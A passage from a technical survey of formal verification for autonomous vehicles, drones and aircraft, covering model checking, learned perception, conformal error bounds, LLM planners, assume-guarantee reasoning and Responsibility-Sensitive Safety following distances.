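| TLC | Visits states one by one | All, in 1.1 to 1.4 seconds | None |
| Alloy | Bounded search with a SAT solver | All, in 0.4 to 0.6 seconds | All, in 1 to 4 seconds |
| NuSMV | Decision diagrams | All, in about 0.01 seconds | All, in 0.02 to 0.6 seconds |

Without assumptions, any combination in a model with 221,184 combinations can follow any other, which gives about 49 billion transitions. A computer that checks a million states or transitions per second could visit every combination in a quarter of a second, but following every transition would take 13.6 hours. Alloy and NuSMV use formulas instead of listing the transitions, and the formula for "any value may come next" is very short.

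The researchers also shortened the decision logic by using a standard algorithm from circuit design to turn the table of 221,184 rows into one condition per action. In a simplified example, the drone lands if it is flying and has either reached its destination or run low on battery. In NuSMV, they could define the actions as abbreviations for these conditions instead of adding 17 variables to the state.

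Alloy's results are weaker than NuSMV's because Alloy searched only runs of up to 50 steps and could have missed a longer counterexample. Dinh and Holvoet also warn against generalising from a single case.

In a companion paper, *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*, Dinh and Holvoet add the code that turns measurements into these variables, for example by deciding whether a battery reading counts as "ok", "low" or "critical". A proof can then detect a badly chosen threshold, and engineers can write assumptions about altitude and distance instead of the program's beliefs.

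Because unlimited or real-valued measurements can take infinitely many values, the tool can only search for counterexamples of limited length. The engineers have to round the measurements to get a complete check, and rounding affects what the proof means. The drone counts an inspection point as visited when its distance from that point is 0. If distances are rounded to whole metres, this could mean anywhere within a metre, depending on how the software rounds. Without rounding, a distance of exactly 0 would almost never occur.

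### Plans that come with a proof

Engineers don't have to verify a planner if they check every plan it produces before a machine uses it. *Formal Methods for Scalable Synthesis and Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Gu, 2022) takes this approach for an automated quarry, where wheel loaders dig up stone and trucks carry it to crushers. A plan has to specify where each machine goes and in what order, so that a set amount of stone reaches the crushers before a deadline.

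Gu describes the problem as a *timed game* between the machines and their environment. A truck controls when it starts unloading, but the environment determines when unloading ends, within a given range, because the speed of the crusher's conveyor belt varies. The solution is a strategy that meets the requirements whatever the timing of the environment's actions.

One method searches the game exhaustively and finds a strategy whenever one exists, but it cannot handle many machines, by which Gu means more than four. For larger groups, a tool called Uppaal Stratego combines reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, with model checking. The learning part produces a strategy, and the model checker checks it. A strategy that passes is correct in the model, but the tool may fail to find a strategy even when one exists.

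Gu keeps these calculations manageable by separating mission planning from driving. The mission planner handles roads, tasks and fixed obstacles, while a lower layer handles steering and people who appear unexpectedly. The mission planner receives only a summary of the lower layer's behavior. In one example, a wheel loader can take a direct road that pedestrians sometimes cross or a detour that always takes 15 units of time. Simulations of the lower layer show that the direct road takes 10 units with a probability of 40% and 18 with a probability of 60%. The direct road is slightly faster on average, at 14.8 units, but a loader that takes it will miss a deadline of 17 units 60% of the time. The plan includes nothing else about the pedestrians, such as where they stand or how they react.

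A proof about such a plan therefore depends on what happens when a machine carries it out. In *Model-Based Policy Synthesis and Test-Case Generation for Autonomous Systems*, Gu and Enoiu verify the strategy but only test the controller that follows it, because they consider formal verification of the controller extremely difficult. When a planned path has corners too sharp for any vehicle, the real path always deviates from it. They test for deviations larger than the plan allows. The strategy also relies on a time range for each action. If the range for loading is 10 to 15 minutes and a truck needs 16, the proof no longer applies.

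Gu offers two ways to check collision avoidance. One estimates probabilities from many simulated runs. The other replaces continuous motion with a discrete-time over-approximation that a model checker can search completely.

### Running the planner's own code

A model of a planner soon becomes outdated, because engineers keep adding rules for special cases. *An Efficient Method for Testing Autonomous Driving Software against Nondeterministic Influences* (Minnerup, 2017) presents STARVEC, a method that instead runs the planner's real code in a simulator. It avoids exploring the same state twice, an idea borrowed from model checking.

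Suppose one of three combinations of sensor and steering errors can apply during each second of a one-minute parking manoeuvre. There are then 3⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸, possible runs, but most of them put the car in almost the same places. In its basic form, STARVEC divides the possible positions, directions and other quantities into cells and continues only one run from each cell. With 1,000 reachable cells around each point of the route, it needs at most 1,000 × 3 × 60 = 180,000 simulated one-second steps. To continue from the middle of a run, it saves the complete state of the simulator and the planner, which takes about 23 kilobytes.

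The car's position and speed are not always enough to tell two states apart. One planner in the thesis usually starts each new trajectory from the car's planned position rather than its actual one, so two cars in the same place can receive different trajectories because their earlier plans differed. Engineers can add internal quantities such as the planned position to the grid as extra dimensions, but each dimension multiplies the number of cells.

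A refined version, STARVEC, replaces the fixed cells with a priority rule. It next explores the state farthest from those already explored, so its coverage becomes steadily denser. Minnerup compared STARVEC with random errors in ten scenes, mainly parking and narrow roads. STARVEC found a collision in every scene, after an average of about 2,000 to 34,000 simulated seconds depending on the scene. Random errors that changed at the same rate produced no collision in six of the scenes, even after a million simulated seconds.

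However, the choice of scenes favoured STARVEC, because Minnerup set the safety margins by running STARVEC and looking for margins at which it would find rare collisions. Even so, in one parking scene, a much simpler search that kept the same error throughout each run found a collision about five times faster.

STARVEC under-approximates what the simulated car can do. Every collision it finds occurs in a real run of the simulated car, but it discards some possible movements, so it can miss other collisions. Two states in the same cell may differ by a few centimetres, and the discarded state may be the one that leads to a crash. STARVEC is therefore a testing method and cannot prove that a planner is safe.

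STARVEC can still reveal bad assumptions about other people. Minnerup gave the planner a rule similar to one used in a Google test car before it hit a bus. The rule assumes that another vehicle will stop if it is on course to hit the car even when the car stands still. STARVEC found collisions that happened because the car had started to move, even though the other vehicle did exactly what the planner had predicted.

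### A learned collision-avoidance policy

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every situation, so it can replace a planner that searches for a plan each time. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the best-known test case. An early prototype used a huge table to choose among five pieces of advice: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. To save memory, researchers trained 45 neural networks to imitate the table. The VNN-COMP problems use these networks, but they concern single pieces of advice, while the system is meant to keep aircraft apart over many steps.

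Bak and Tran (2022) checked the whole loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They rounded the positions, directions and speeds that the networks receive, which left a finite number of inputs. They could then run the network on each input instead of having to prove anything about the values in between.

The search ran backwards from collisions. For each set of states in which the aircraft were too close, the tool calculated where they could have been one step earlier if the system had given a particular piece of advice. It kept only the earlier states in which the network gives that advice, then repeated the calculation. The rounded system would have been safe if every such chain had ended before reaching a possible starting state, but some chains reached one. Bak and Tran then made the rounding finer until they found collisions that also happen in the original,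 unrounded system.

The model had perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed advice instantly, and an intruder that flew only in a straight line. These simplifications would have limited a proof of safety, but they make the counterexample more convincing, because a model that also allowed sensor errors and turning intruders would still contain the same collisions. The result applies to the networks that imitate an early prototype, not to the ACAS Xu system that was later standardised.

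*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) studied neural networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend. It started from a proof of which actions are safe in each situation, then checked whether the network ever chooses any other action. This proved safety for an unlimited time in some scenarios and identified all the regions where the network's advice breaks the safety conditions in others.

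### Language models as planners

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents a tool that can check a language model in a similar way if the task has few states. The tool describes a state in words, prompts the language model for an action, and computes which states could follow. It repeats this until no new states appear, then passes the result to an ordinary probabilistic model checker. The tool visits only the states that the language model's choices can lead to, and treats the language model as a black box.

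The tests used small grid worlds and openly available language models, which generally did worse than policies trained by reinforcement learning. Newer language models may choose better actions, but this kind of check still needs one answer from the model for each state. At one second per answer, checking the 1.44 million states of the crossing with one pedestrian could take up to 17 days.

The method also requires the language model to always give the same answer to the same description, and to use only the current state as input. Many AI agents keep a record of earlier observations and actions, which multiplies the number of states, as a tracker's memory does.

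Checking each plan separately avoids this problem, because the check does not depend on how the language model produced the plan. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had language models translate written plans into a form that a model checker can read, and the expected behaviour into temporal logic. On a simplified set of test plans, the version with GPT-5 reached an F1 score of 96.3%, where 100% would mean that it classified every plan correctly. Its translations almost always had correct syntax but did not always preserve the meaning. For a plan such as "drive on when the crossing is clear", a translation might treat "clear" as "the detector reports no pedestrian", and the model checker's proof would then not cover pedestrians that the detector missed.

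## What changes when a learned perception system is part of the loop?

A model checker can try every distance a planner might receive, because distances are numbers in a known range. Camera images are much harder to cover, because nobody has a usable formula for the images each state of the world can produce. An image depends on the car's position and on the height of the sun, worn paint, raindrops on the lens and the colour of a pedestrian's coat.

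Covering every possible image instead would be infeasible. A small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values with 256 levels each, so there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ such images. Almost all are noise that no camera would record. A network may respond to noise in any way, so a proof that had to cover it would fail.

The perception network's size also makes the loop hard to verify. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) notes that perception networks can have billions of parameters, which rules out formal verification for most realistic ones. Verifying even a single pass through a small network is an NP-complete problem, and a loop needs many passes. One braking controller used as a research test case has 700 ReLU neurons, excluding the network that reads the images. Over 238 decisions, or about 12 seconds, an exact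 search would have to consider combinations of 166,600 on-or-off neuron states.

### One picture at a time

Tools can often prove that a network is robust around a single picture, meaning that its answer stays the same even if every pixel changes slightly. But even many such proofs together do not show that the loop containing the network is safe.

As a car moves forward, some pixels usually change a lot from one camera picture to the next. The edge of a kerb may shift by one pixel, for example, which can turn a dark pixel bright. The new picture then lies far outside a set that lets each pixel change by only 1%. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026) that a set large enough to contain the same street at night also contains pictures that no camera could take, and the network may fail on those.

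A network can also pass the robustness check while being wrong. For example, it passes if it overlooks a pedestrian in dark clothing and still overlooks her after every small change to the image.

Small errors can also build up. Suppose an aircraft steers towards the centreline its network estimates. If the network places the line two metres too far left in every picture, the aircraft will taxi two metres off centre, however stable each estimate is. If the errors varied in direction from picture to picture, they would mostly cancel. We cannot distinguish these cases with a proof about one picture, because they differ in the sequence of errors.

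### Drawing the runway with geometry

Researchers therefore replace the camera, and often the network too, with something simpler. In *NNLander-VeriF* (2022), Santa Cruz and Shoukry used camera geometry to calculate the image of a runway as an aircraft approaches it. A simple camera shows a point X metres to the side and Z metres ahead at f·X/Z pixels from the centre of the image, where f depends on the lens. If f is 500, a runway edge 20 metres to the side appears 10 pixels from the centre from 1,000 metres away, and 20 pixels from 500 metres away.

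Santa Cruz and Shoukry wrote this calculation as a neural network whose weights they set by hand, then connected it to the network that steers the aircraft. The combined network takes the aircraft's state as input instead of a picture. This let them split the problem of verifying the loop into questions about a network with few inputs, which existing tools can answer.

The resulting guarantee involves no probabilities, but it holds only in a world that contains just the runway. Mitra and colleagues classify the environment in such models as deterministic, meaning that each aircraft position produces exactly one image. The model omits shadows, worn markings and other aircraft on the runway.

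### Generated pictures

In *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2022), Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues instead trained a network to produce the pictures. They used a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce pictures while a second network learns to tell them from real ones. Their test case was an aircraft taxiing along a runway with a camera on its wing. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading and two random numbers, and produces a greyscale picture of 8 × 16 pixels.

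They trained the generator on pictures from a flight simulator, then trained a smaller network of 232,000 parameters to imitate it, because the original was too hard to verify. Joining this smaller generator to the perception network again gives a network with only a few inputs. They divided the aircraft's states, up to 10 metres from the centreline and 10 degrees off course, into 128 × 128 cells and checked the cells with standard tools.

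A proof of this kind covers every picture the generator can produce, but the generator may never produce the glare seen on a real runway. The generator's random inputs also have no physical meaning, and Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) point out in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* that a range of them corresponds to no clear range of conditions. An engineer who reads that the aircraft is safe for all values from −0.8 to 0.8 cannot tell whether this includes rain.

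### Tables of errors

A table of detector errors can replace the camera and the network together. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) used one in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, a case study of the TaxiNet network, which estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. They ran the network on images with known positions and counted how often it reported each position for each true one, which gave them a *confusion matrix*. A table with five sideways positions and three headings needs 15 × 15 = 225 probabilities, however many pixels the camera has.

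A model checker can use the table, the controller and a model of the aircraft's motion to compute the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway.

The probabilities in the table are estimates. If an error occurs in one image out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore calculated with intervals as well as single values. But an interval accounts only for the limited number of images, not for whether they represent the conditions in which the system will operate. If all the images were taken on sunny days, the estimates may not hold in other weather.

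The 2025 successor study, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, combines separate tables for different conditions with a proof rule that bounds the probability of failure however the conditions vary. Engineers therefore do not have to predict when the weather will change. The researchers applied the method to the taxiing aircraft and to a simulated racing car that uses lidar. They still need representative images for every condition, and they have no table for conditions that nobody anticipated.

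For object detectors, Mitra and colleagues describe tables that also depend on distance, like the detection rates in Cleaveland and colleagues' braking model.

### From a wrong frame to a violation

A table that depends only on the current state leaves out correlated errors, such as the runs of misses that fog causes.

Suppose a detector delivers ten frames a second and is wrong in one frame out of 1,000. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one wrong frame in a minute is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or 45%. A single wrong frame may be harmless because the next one corrects it. If the car violates its safety property when five frames in a row are wrong, independent errors have a negligible probability of producing such a run, about 600 × 0.001⁵ per minute.

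Now suppose an error has a 90% chance of persisting into the next frame, for example because the sun is low behind the pedestrian. New errors start less often, so the detector is still wrong in one frame out of 1,000 overall.

| | Independent errors | Persistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong frames overall | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| At least one wrong frame in a minute | 45% | 5.9% |
| Five wrong frames in a row in a minute | 0.00000000006% | 3.9% |

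When errors persist, the car violates the property about once every 26 minutes of driving. Assuming that errors are independent overstates the chance of at least one error by a factor of eight, but understates the chance of the dangerous run of errors by a factor of more than 60 billion.

Engineers can add the last few reports to the state, as Cleaveland and colleagues did in their braking model, but this multiplies the number of states. They can also avoid any assumption about dependence by using the sum of the error probabilities for the individual frames as an upper limit on the probability of at least one error. This limit is 60% for one minute. After 1,000 frames, or 100 seconds, it reaches 100% and is useless.

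### Limits on the error

A *perception contract* limits how wrong the reports may be in each state, for example by requiring the reported distance to be within two metres of the true one. Mitra and colleagues describe a proof in two parts. Engineers first verify that the system is safe for every report the contract allows, which they can do with established methods that don't analyse neural networks. With that two-metre margin, a car that needs 11.4 metres to stop would have to brake at a reported distance of 13.4 metres. Engineers must then show that the real perception system meets the contract.

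A tool for verifying neural networks cannot do the second part of the proof, because the contract compares the network's report with the true distance, and the picture the network receives does not contain that distance. Researchers have to collect pictures for which they know the true distance and measure the network's errors. They have also used contracts to look for safe operating conditions. For an automated landing, they started with a wide range of daylight and sun angles and narrowed it until both parts of the proof succeeded.

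*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns such measurements into a limit that holds with a stated probability. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) applies it to whole runs instead of single frames. In the simplest case, a tester would record 1,500 runs, note the largest error in each, and sort these numbers. The errors in a new run from the same source would then all stay within the 1,426th smallest number with a probability of at least 95%. Errors within a run may depend on one another in any way, because each run contributes only one number.

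Treating the steps separately would need more data. For a run of 90 steps to stay within its limits with 95% probability, each step could have a failure probability of at most 0.05/90. The method would then need at least 1,799 runs to give any finite limit.

A single error limit for all states would be loose, because errors cluster in certain places. Geng and colleagues' racing car, for example, makes most of its errors near a corner. They therefore use a search algorithm to divide the state space into regions, each with its own error limit, and share the permitted 5% among the regions. A second tool then computes where the car could go if its perception made the worst error allowed in each region it enters.

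They tested this on the mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain speed. A network estimated the car's position from blurred pictures. With seven regions, the computed sets of possible positions were 21% smaller in total than with the best competing method, which varies the limit over time instead of by region. But the computation took 256 hours instead of 48, because the tool had to follow both possibilities whenever the car could be on either side of a boundary.

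The racing car was a one-tenth-scale model with a 21-beam lidar. Its controller steers either fully left or fully right, depending on the sign of the estimated error. When the estimate could have either sign, the tool has to follow both turns, so 50 such decisions could produce 2⁵⁰ branches, or about 10¹⁵. Geng and colleagues merged similar branches and kept at most 300 per step. They proved that, with a probability of at least 95%, the car stays at least 20.95 centimetres from the walls for five seconds. Keeping only 50 branches cut the computation from 212 hours to 74 and lowered the proven minimum distance to 19.92 centimetres, while keeping 25 lowered it to 8.99 centimetres.

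These results assume that new runs come from the same source as the recorded ones, including the starting positions, the surroundings and the controller. Changing the controller would require new recordings. The guarantee also covers only one corner, and the permitted 5% failure probabilities add up to 100% over 20 corners. To guarantee a failure probability of at most one in a million per corner, the method would need at least 999,999 recorded runs.

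### Taking a table to a new place

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* addresses what happens when conditions change after the proof. The researchers divide the state space into tiles, collect 100 or 200 reports in each tile, and calculate an interval for the probability of each report. A model checker then finds the worst probabilities within these intervals and uses them to calculate a lower limit on the chance of success. For a new environment, the researchers collect more reports and calculate how likely each tile's new error rates are to fit the old intervals.

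In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a waypoint without hitting two barriers. From the far corner, the model checker guaranteed only a 0.69 probability of success, although the agent succeeded in all 1,000 simulated runs. A correct proof can therefore make a reliable system look dangerous. Part of the gap comes from the size of the tiles. In a separate comparison, reducing the tile width from 1 unit to 0.75 raised the guaranteed probability from 0.036 to 0.695.

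The second test used the mountain car again, with noisy pictures. The paper reports a guaranteed success probability of 0.9991 for two starting states, but both are close to the goal, and the difficult part of the task is getting out of the valley. In one, the car is 0.25 units from the goal and moves 0.07 units per step, so it arrives after about four steps.

The comparison of environments worked well for the waypoint. The median confidence over all tiles was between 0.65 and 0.78 when conditions were unchanged, and zero for all ten environments with shifted errors. But up to half of the tiles could fit worse than the median, possibly including the ones beside a barrier, and the paper's theorem requires the intervals to be right in every tile.

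The published algorithm corrects its confidence intervals for the number of possible reports within a tile, but not for the number of tiles. With 95% confidence in each of 1,008 tiles, about 50 tiles could have a wrong interval, so confidence in the whole model may be well below 95%. The model also draws new environmental conditions at every step, so its results could be wrong when glare persists, in the way the last table illustrates.

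### Learned world models

Akinwande and colleagues also use generated pictures, but theirs vary with physical quantities. Their *world model* is a network that draws what the camera would see. In the colour version of an emergency-braking test, its inputs are the car's distance from a stationary obstacle, the car's speed and the height of the sun. They trained this network, which has 28,591 parameters, on pictures from CARLA, a driving simulator, taken during approaches with the sun anywhere from the horizon to directly overhead. A proof can then cover every sun height in that range, which an engineer can understand and check.

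The tool lets the sun take any height at each step. This is unrealistic, but it avoids the error of assuming independence, because the allowed sequences include one where the sun stays at the worst height throughout.

Akinwande and colleagues divide the closed loop's two quantities, a distance of up to 60 metres and a speed of up to 30 m/s, into a grid of 100 × 100 cells. For each cell, they first simulate thousands of approaches to look for a crash. If they find none, they calculate all the states the car could reach, and split the cell into smaller pieces if the result is too imprecise. Like Bak and Tran, they also work backwards from a collision to the states that could lead to it. If the car cannot be in any of those states at the right time, the cell is safe. Working backwards decided 4,216 of the 4,677 cells they proved safe in the colour version, because the forward calculation becomes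 less precise with every step.

| Pictures from | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, grey, tool of Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| GAN, grey, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| World model, colour, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The crashes are a poor measure of the network's quality. In this model the car can brake at no more than 7.9 m/s², so no controller could stop it in time from about 32% of all combinations of distance and speed. The researchers had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells.

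The complete result for the grey version is an advance, but it applies to the GAN, whose pictures are less faithful than the world model's. The colour world model scored 0.82 for similarity to held-out simulator pictures, where 1 means identical, while the colour GAN scored 0.49 and the grey GAN 0.45. The grey result also covers only random numbers between −0.01 and 0.01, which have no physical meaning.

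A similarity score is an average, but a safety proof must cover every image that could affect braking. Akinwande and colleagues state that there is no formal guarantee that the world model's images match those of the camera it replaces. If the simulator draws a shadow that the world model leaves out, the perception network may misjudge the distance in the simulator, and the proof would not reveal the error. The proof would also not account for differences between the simulator and a real street.

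Their tests also show that a more accurate network can be harder to verify. With a small perception network that misjudges the distance by 38 centimetres on average, the tool proved 120 cells safe in about ten GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor). With a larger network that errs by only 17 centimetres, it proved ten cells safe. The larger network uses attention, the mechanism transformers rely on, which verification tools still approximate poorly.

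### Steering straight from pixels

Some cars use a single *end-to-end* network that turns camera images directly into steering commands. Without a separate perception system, there is no reported distance for a contract to compare with the true distance.

Ghalan and colleagues trained four such networks, two on a simulated highway and two on a simulated city road with tighter bends. On each road, one network learned only from clear conditions, and the other also learned from fog, night and low sun. The networks control only the steering, and the speed is a constant 20 mph.

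To describe fog, the researchers took a clear picture and a foggy picture from exactly the same spot and blended them:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_fog − x_clear)

As s goes from 0 to 1, the picture changes from clear to fully foggy. The tool therefore handles one unknown number instead of thousands of pixels. It splits the range of s into 16 pieces and computes how far the steering could deviate in each. On the city road it does this at 133 places, and s can differ between them.

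Ghalan and colleagues then calculate how much steering deviation is safe. If a car with speed v and a distance L between its axles holds a small steering error Δδ for T seconds, it moves sideways by v²T²Δδ/(2L). Their car has 67 centimetres to spare on each side. They set T to 1.85 seconds, a value they had fitted to highway test drives, and get a limit of 0.84 degrees. A network passes if its deviation, averaged over the whole lap, cannot exceed this limit.

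The method agreed with simulated driving in ten of the 12 combinations of network, road and condition. These exclude clear conditions, where the deviation is zero by definition. All five combinations that passed stayed in their lane, although one had no margin left, to the nearest hundredth of a foot. Of the seven that did not pass, five left their lane. The other two drove well, but would exceed the limit if the strength of the fog or darkness varied from place to place in the worst possible way.

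This guarantee is weak, however, because it is based on an average. A steering error of 3.5 degrees that lasts 1.85 seconds pushes the car 2.8 metres to the side, well out of its lane. If the error happens at only one of 133 places, it adds only 0.03 degrees to the average. Errors to the left in one bend can also cancel errors to the right in another. Ghalan and colleagues first judged each network by the picture it did worst on, but this rejected networks that drove without trouble.

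Two of Ghalan and colleagues' results suggest that the average deviation misses real failures. On the city road, the network trained only in clear conditions had an average deviation of 69% of the limit in full fog and 37% in full low sun, yet the car left its lane on every lap. The researchers point to intermediate strengths, where the deviation rises to 101% and 187% of the limit. But the laps failed at full strength, where the average was within the limit, so the higher deviations at intermediate strengths do not explain the failures. The method correctly rejected both combinations, but perhaps for the wrong reason.

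Blended pictures don't quite match real conditions either. Fog hides distant objects more than near ones. If full fog leaves 10% of the contrast of a distant lane marking, fog of half the density leaves about 32%, while the half-and-half blend leaves 55%. The researchers had rejected a mathematical model of fog because the network reacted to it much more strongly than to the simulator's fog, although the pictures looked alike. The network could react too strongly to the blends as well.

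Above all, the calculation does not model how a wrong steering command would change the next picture. It uses the fitted 1.85 seconds to represent everything that happens between a steering error and its correction.

### The distance to a driving system

The size of a loop, the length of time the proof covers and the computation it needs give some idea of how far these methods are from being able to verify a real car.

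| Loop | Quantities in the state | Divided into | Computation | Time covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, Geng and colleagues | 2 | 7 regions | 256 hours | 90 steps |
| Racing car, Geng and colleagues | 4 | 9 regions | 212 hours | 5 seconds |
| Waypoint, *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation* | 2 | 576 tiles | 2 minutes to build the model | 100 steps |
| Mountain car, *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation* | 2 | 1,008 tiles | 5 minutes to build the model | 200 steps |
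| Braking, grey, Akinwande and colleagues | 2 | 10,000 cells | 1,043 GPU-hours | 12 seconds |
| Braking, colour, Akinwande and colleagues | 2 | 10,000 cells | 550 GPU-hours so far | 12 seconds |
| Steering, Ghalan and colleagues | no search of states | 133 places on the city road | minutes per condition | single pictures |

The largest of these loops has four quantities, whereas a crossing with five pedestrians has 22. None of the loops includes another moving person or vehicle, or a planner that chooses between actions such as waiting and overtaking. None of the proofs covers more than a few seconds of driving.

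Adding pedestrians to the braking test would greatly increase the computation needed for the proof. Suppose one pedestrian walks straight across the road, with 100 intervals each for her position and speed. The grid would grow from 10,000 cells to 100 million. At the grey version's average computing time per cell, the proof would need about 10 million GPU-hours, or six weeks on 10,000 processors. With a second pedestrian, it would take the same processors about 1,200 years. Improved methods could reduce these times a great deal, since 2,669 of the easier cells together took less than ten GPU-hours. Even if every cell were that easy, the proof for two pedestrians would still take more than 40 years on the 10,000 processors.

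Contracts and conformal limits avoid part of this difficulty because they remove the images from the search. But the perception systems in these loops estimate a quantity that always exists, such as the distance to a known obstacle or the car's own position. A car in a city also has to discover how many people are there. If its detector misses a pedestrian, it reports no distance to compare with the true one, so a two-metre limit on the error does not apply. An error table can include missed pedestrians, but only at the rate the detector missed them in images already collected.

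## Can assumptions about the environment make the proof smaller?

An assumption can replace part of the closed loop, so that a tool no longer has to combine that part's states with all the others. This can make a proof far smaller, but someone then has to show that the assumption is true. In the standard method, *assume-guarantee reasoning*, engineers prove each part under a stated assumption about the others, then prove that the assumptions fit together.

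Let ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ mean that part M satisfies G in any surroundings that satisfy A. For a system S, an environment E and a property P, the basic rule is:

If ⟨A⟩ S ⟨P⟩ and ⟨true⟩ E ⟨A⟩, then S ∥ E ⊨ P.

The claim about S refers to A but not to E, and therefore a tool can check it without any of the environment's states. The claim about E has "true" as its assumption, so E must satisfy A whatever the system does.

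### Splitting the crossing

The full product for the crossing with five pedestrians has 1.5 × 10¹⁵ states, which would take 48 years to visit. If engineers assume that nobody is on the crossing unless the detector has been reporting a pedestrian for at least two seconds, they can check the car with a timer that records how long the warning has lasted, instead of with the pedestrians. A timer that counts tenths of a second up to two seconds has 21 values, so this check covers 8,000 × 21 = 168,000 states. To check the environment, they combine the timer with one pedestrian and the detector's reports about her, which gives 180 × 21 = 3,780 states. If all five pedestrians follow the same rules, one such check is enough. The two checks together take about 0.2 seconds.

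The results can be combined because a report of any pedestrian also switches on the car's warning. They cover failures that involve two pedestrians, such as the one in which the car slows for one person and a second steps out as the car speeds up again, because the second pedestrian cannot reach the crossing without two seconds' warning of her own.

The difficulty now is finding an assumption that lets both checks pass. If two seconds is too short for the car to stop or get clear, the car check fails. If engineers assume ten seconds, the pedestrian check fails because people step off the kerb sooner than that. The pedestrian check also fails if the model allows the detector to miss her, so engineers need a guarantee about the detector as well.

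### Circular promises

The basic rule requires the pedestrians' guarantee to hold whatever the car does. But real pedestrians react to cars, so their guarantee may depend on an assumption about the car, while the car's guarantee depends on an assumption about them.

Suppose a car and a pedestrian meet at the crossing, and each will eventually go if the other eventually does. Both conditions hold even if both parties wait forever, so they don't prove that both eventually go.

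Safety properties can fail in the same way. Suppose the car is off the crossing whenever the pedestrian is off it, and the pedestrian is off it whenever the car is off it. Both could still be on the crossing at once, because the two conditions hold if the car and pedestrian always enter and leave together.

Circular reasoning about safety is sound if each promise depends only on the past. Suppose both parties keep their promises at the start, and each keeps its promise at the next step as long as the other has kept its own so far. Then neither can be the first to break its promise, whether alone or at the same time as the other, because both had kept their promises until then. By induction, both keep them forever. This argument doesn't work for liveness, because waiting for any finite time doesn't break a promise to go eventually.

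### A safe following distance

The best-known system of assumptions and guarantees for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed in 2017. They point out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot ensure that none of them will hit it. They therefore want to prove that the car never causes an accident, provided that other road users behave within reasonable limits.

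RSS turns five common-sense rules into formulas. A driver should not run into the car in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on having the right of way. A driver should also take care where visibility is poor, and avoid any accident they can without causing another.

The rule about the car in front shows how the proofs work. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car keeps accelerating until it responds, then brakes at the lowest rate the rule permits. Suppose the rear car has speed v₁, response time τ, maximum acceleration a and minimum braking b. The front car has speed v₂ and maximum braking B, which is greater than b. The rear car then needs a gap of

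d = v₁τ + ½aτ² + (v₁ + aτ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B),

or no gap if this is negative.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with τ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car travels 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. It then needs 55.1 metres to stop, for a total of 65.4 metres. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of travel at 20 m/s.

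The formula uses only the two cars' stopping positions, but it also rules out a collision before they stop. After their speeds become equal, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The smallest gap therefore occurs either at the start or at the end.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend this to a whole drive by induction. Whenever the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must respond as the formula assumes until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Each such episode begins at exactly the safe distance, so none can end in a collision. The result covers drives of any length, which a search of a fixed number of steps could not do.

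The distance depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Safe distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The rear car responds in 1 second | 56.5 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| The front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| The front car may stop instantly | 65.4 m |

The rear car cannot determine how hard the car in front can brake. If the assumed limit is 8 m/s² and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the front car stops in five metres less than expected. In the worst case, the rear car hits it at 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). Assuming a higher limit makes the proof apply to more real situations, but it also makes the car leave larger gaps. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because they determine what every driver may expect of others.

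RSS also avoids searching through combinations of other cars' actions. The software calculates the highest safe acceleration for each nearby car separately, then uses the lowest of these limits, so 30 nearby cars require 30 calculations.

This works because of how the researchers chose the rules. If RSS also required a driver to speed up when someone approaches fast from behind, a car could have to accelerate because of the car behind and brake because of the car in front. The software would then have to consider all the cars together to resolve such contradictions.

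### Machine-checked proofs

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved the following rule with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for models that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. Their proof rests on a condition that every step preserves:

x₁ + v₁²/(2b) ≤ x₂ + v₂²/(2B),

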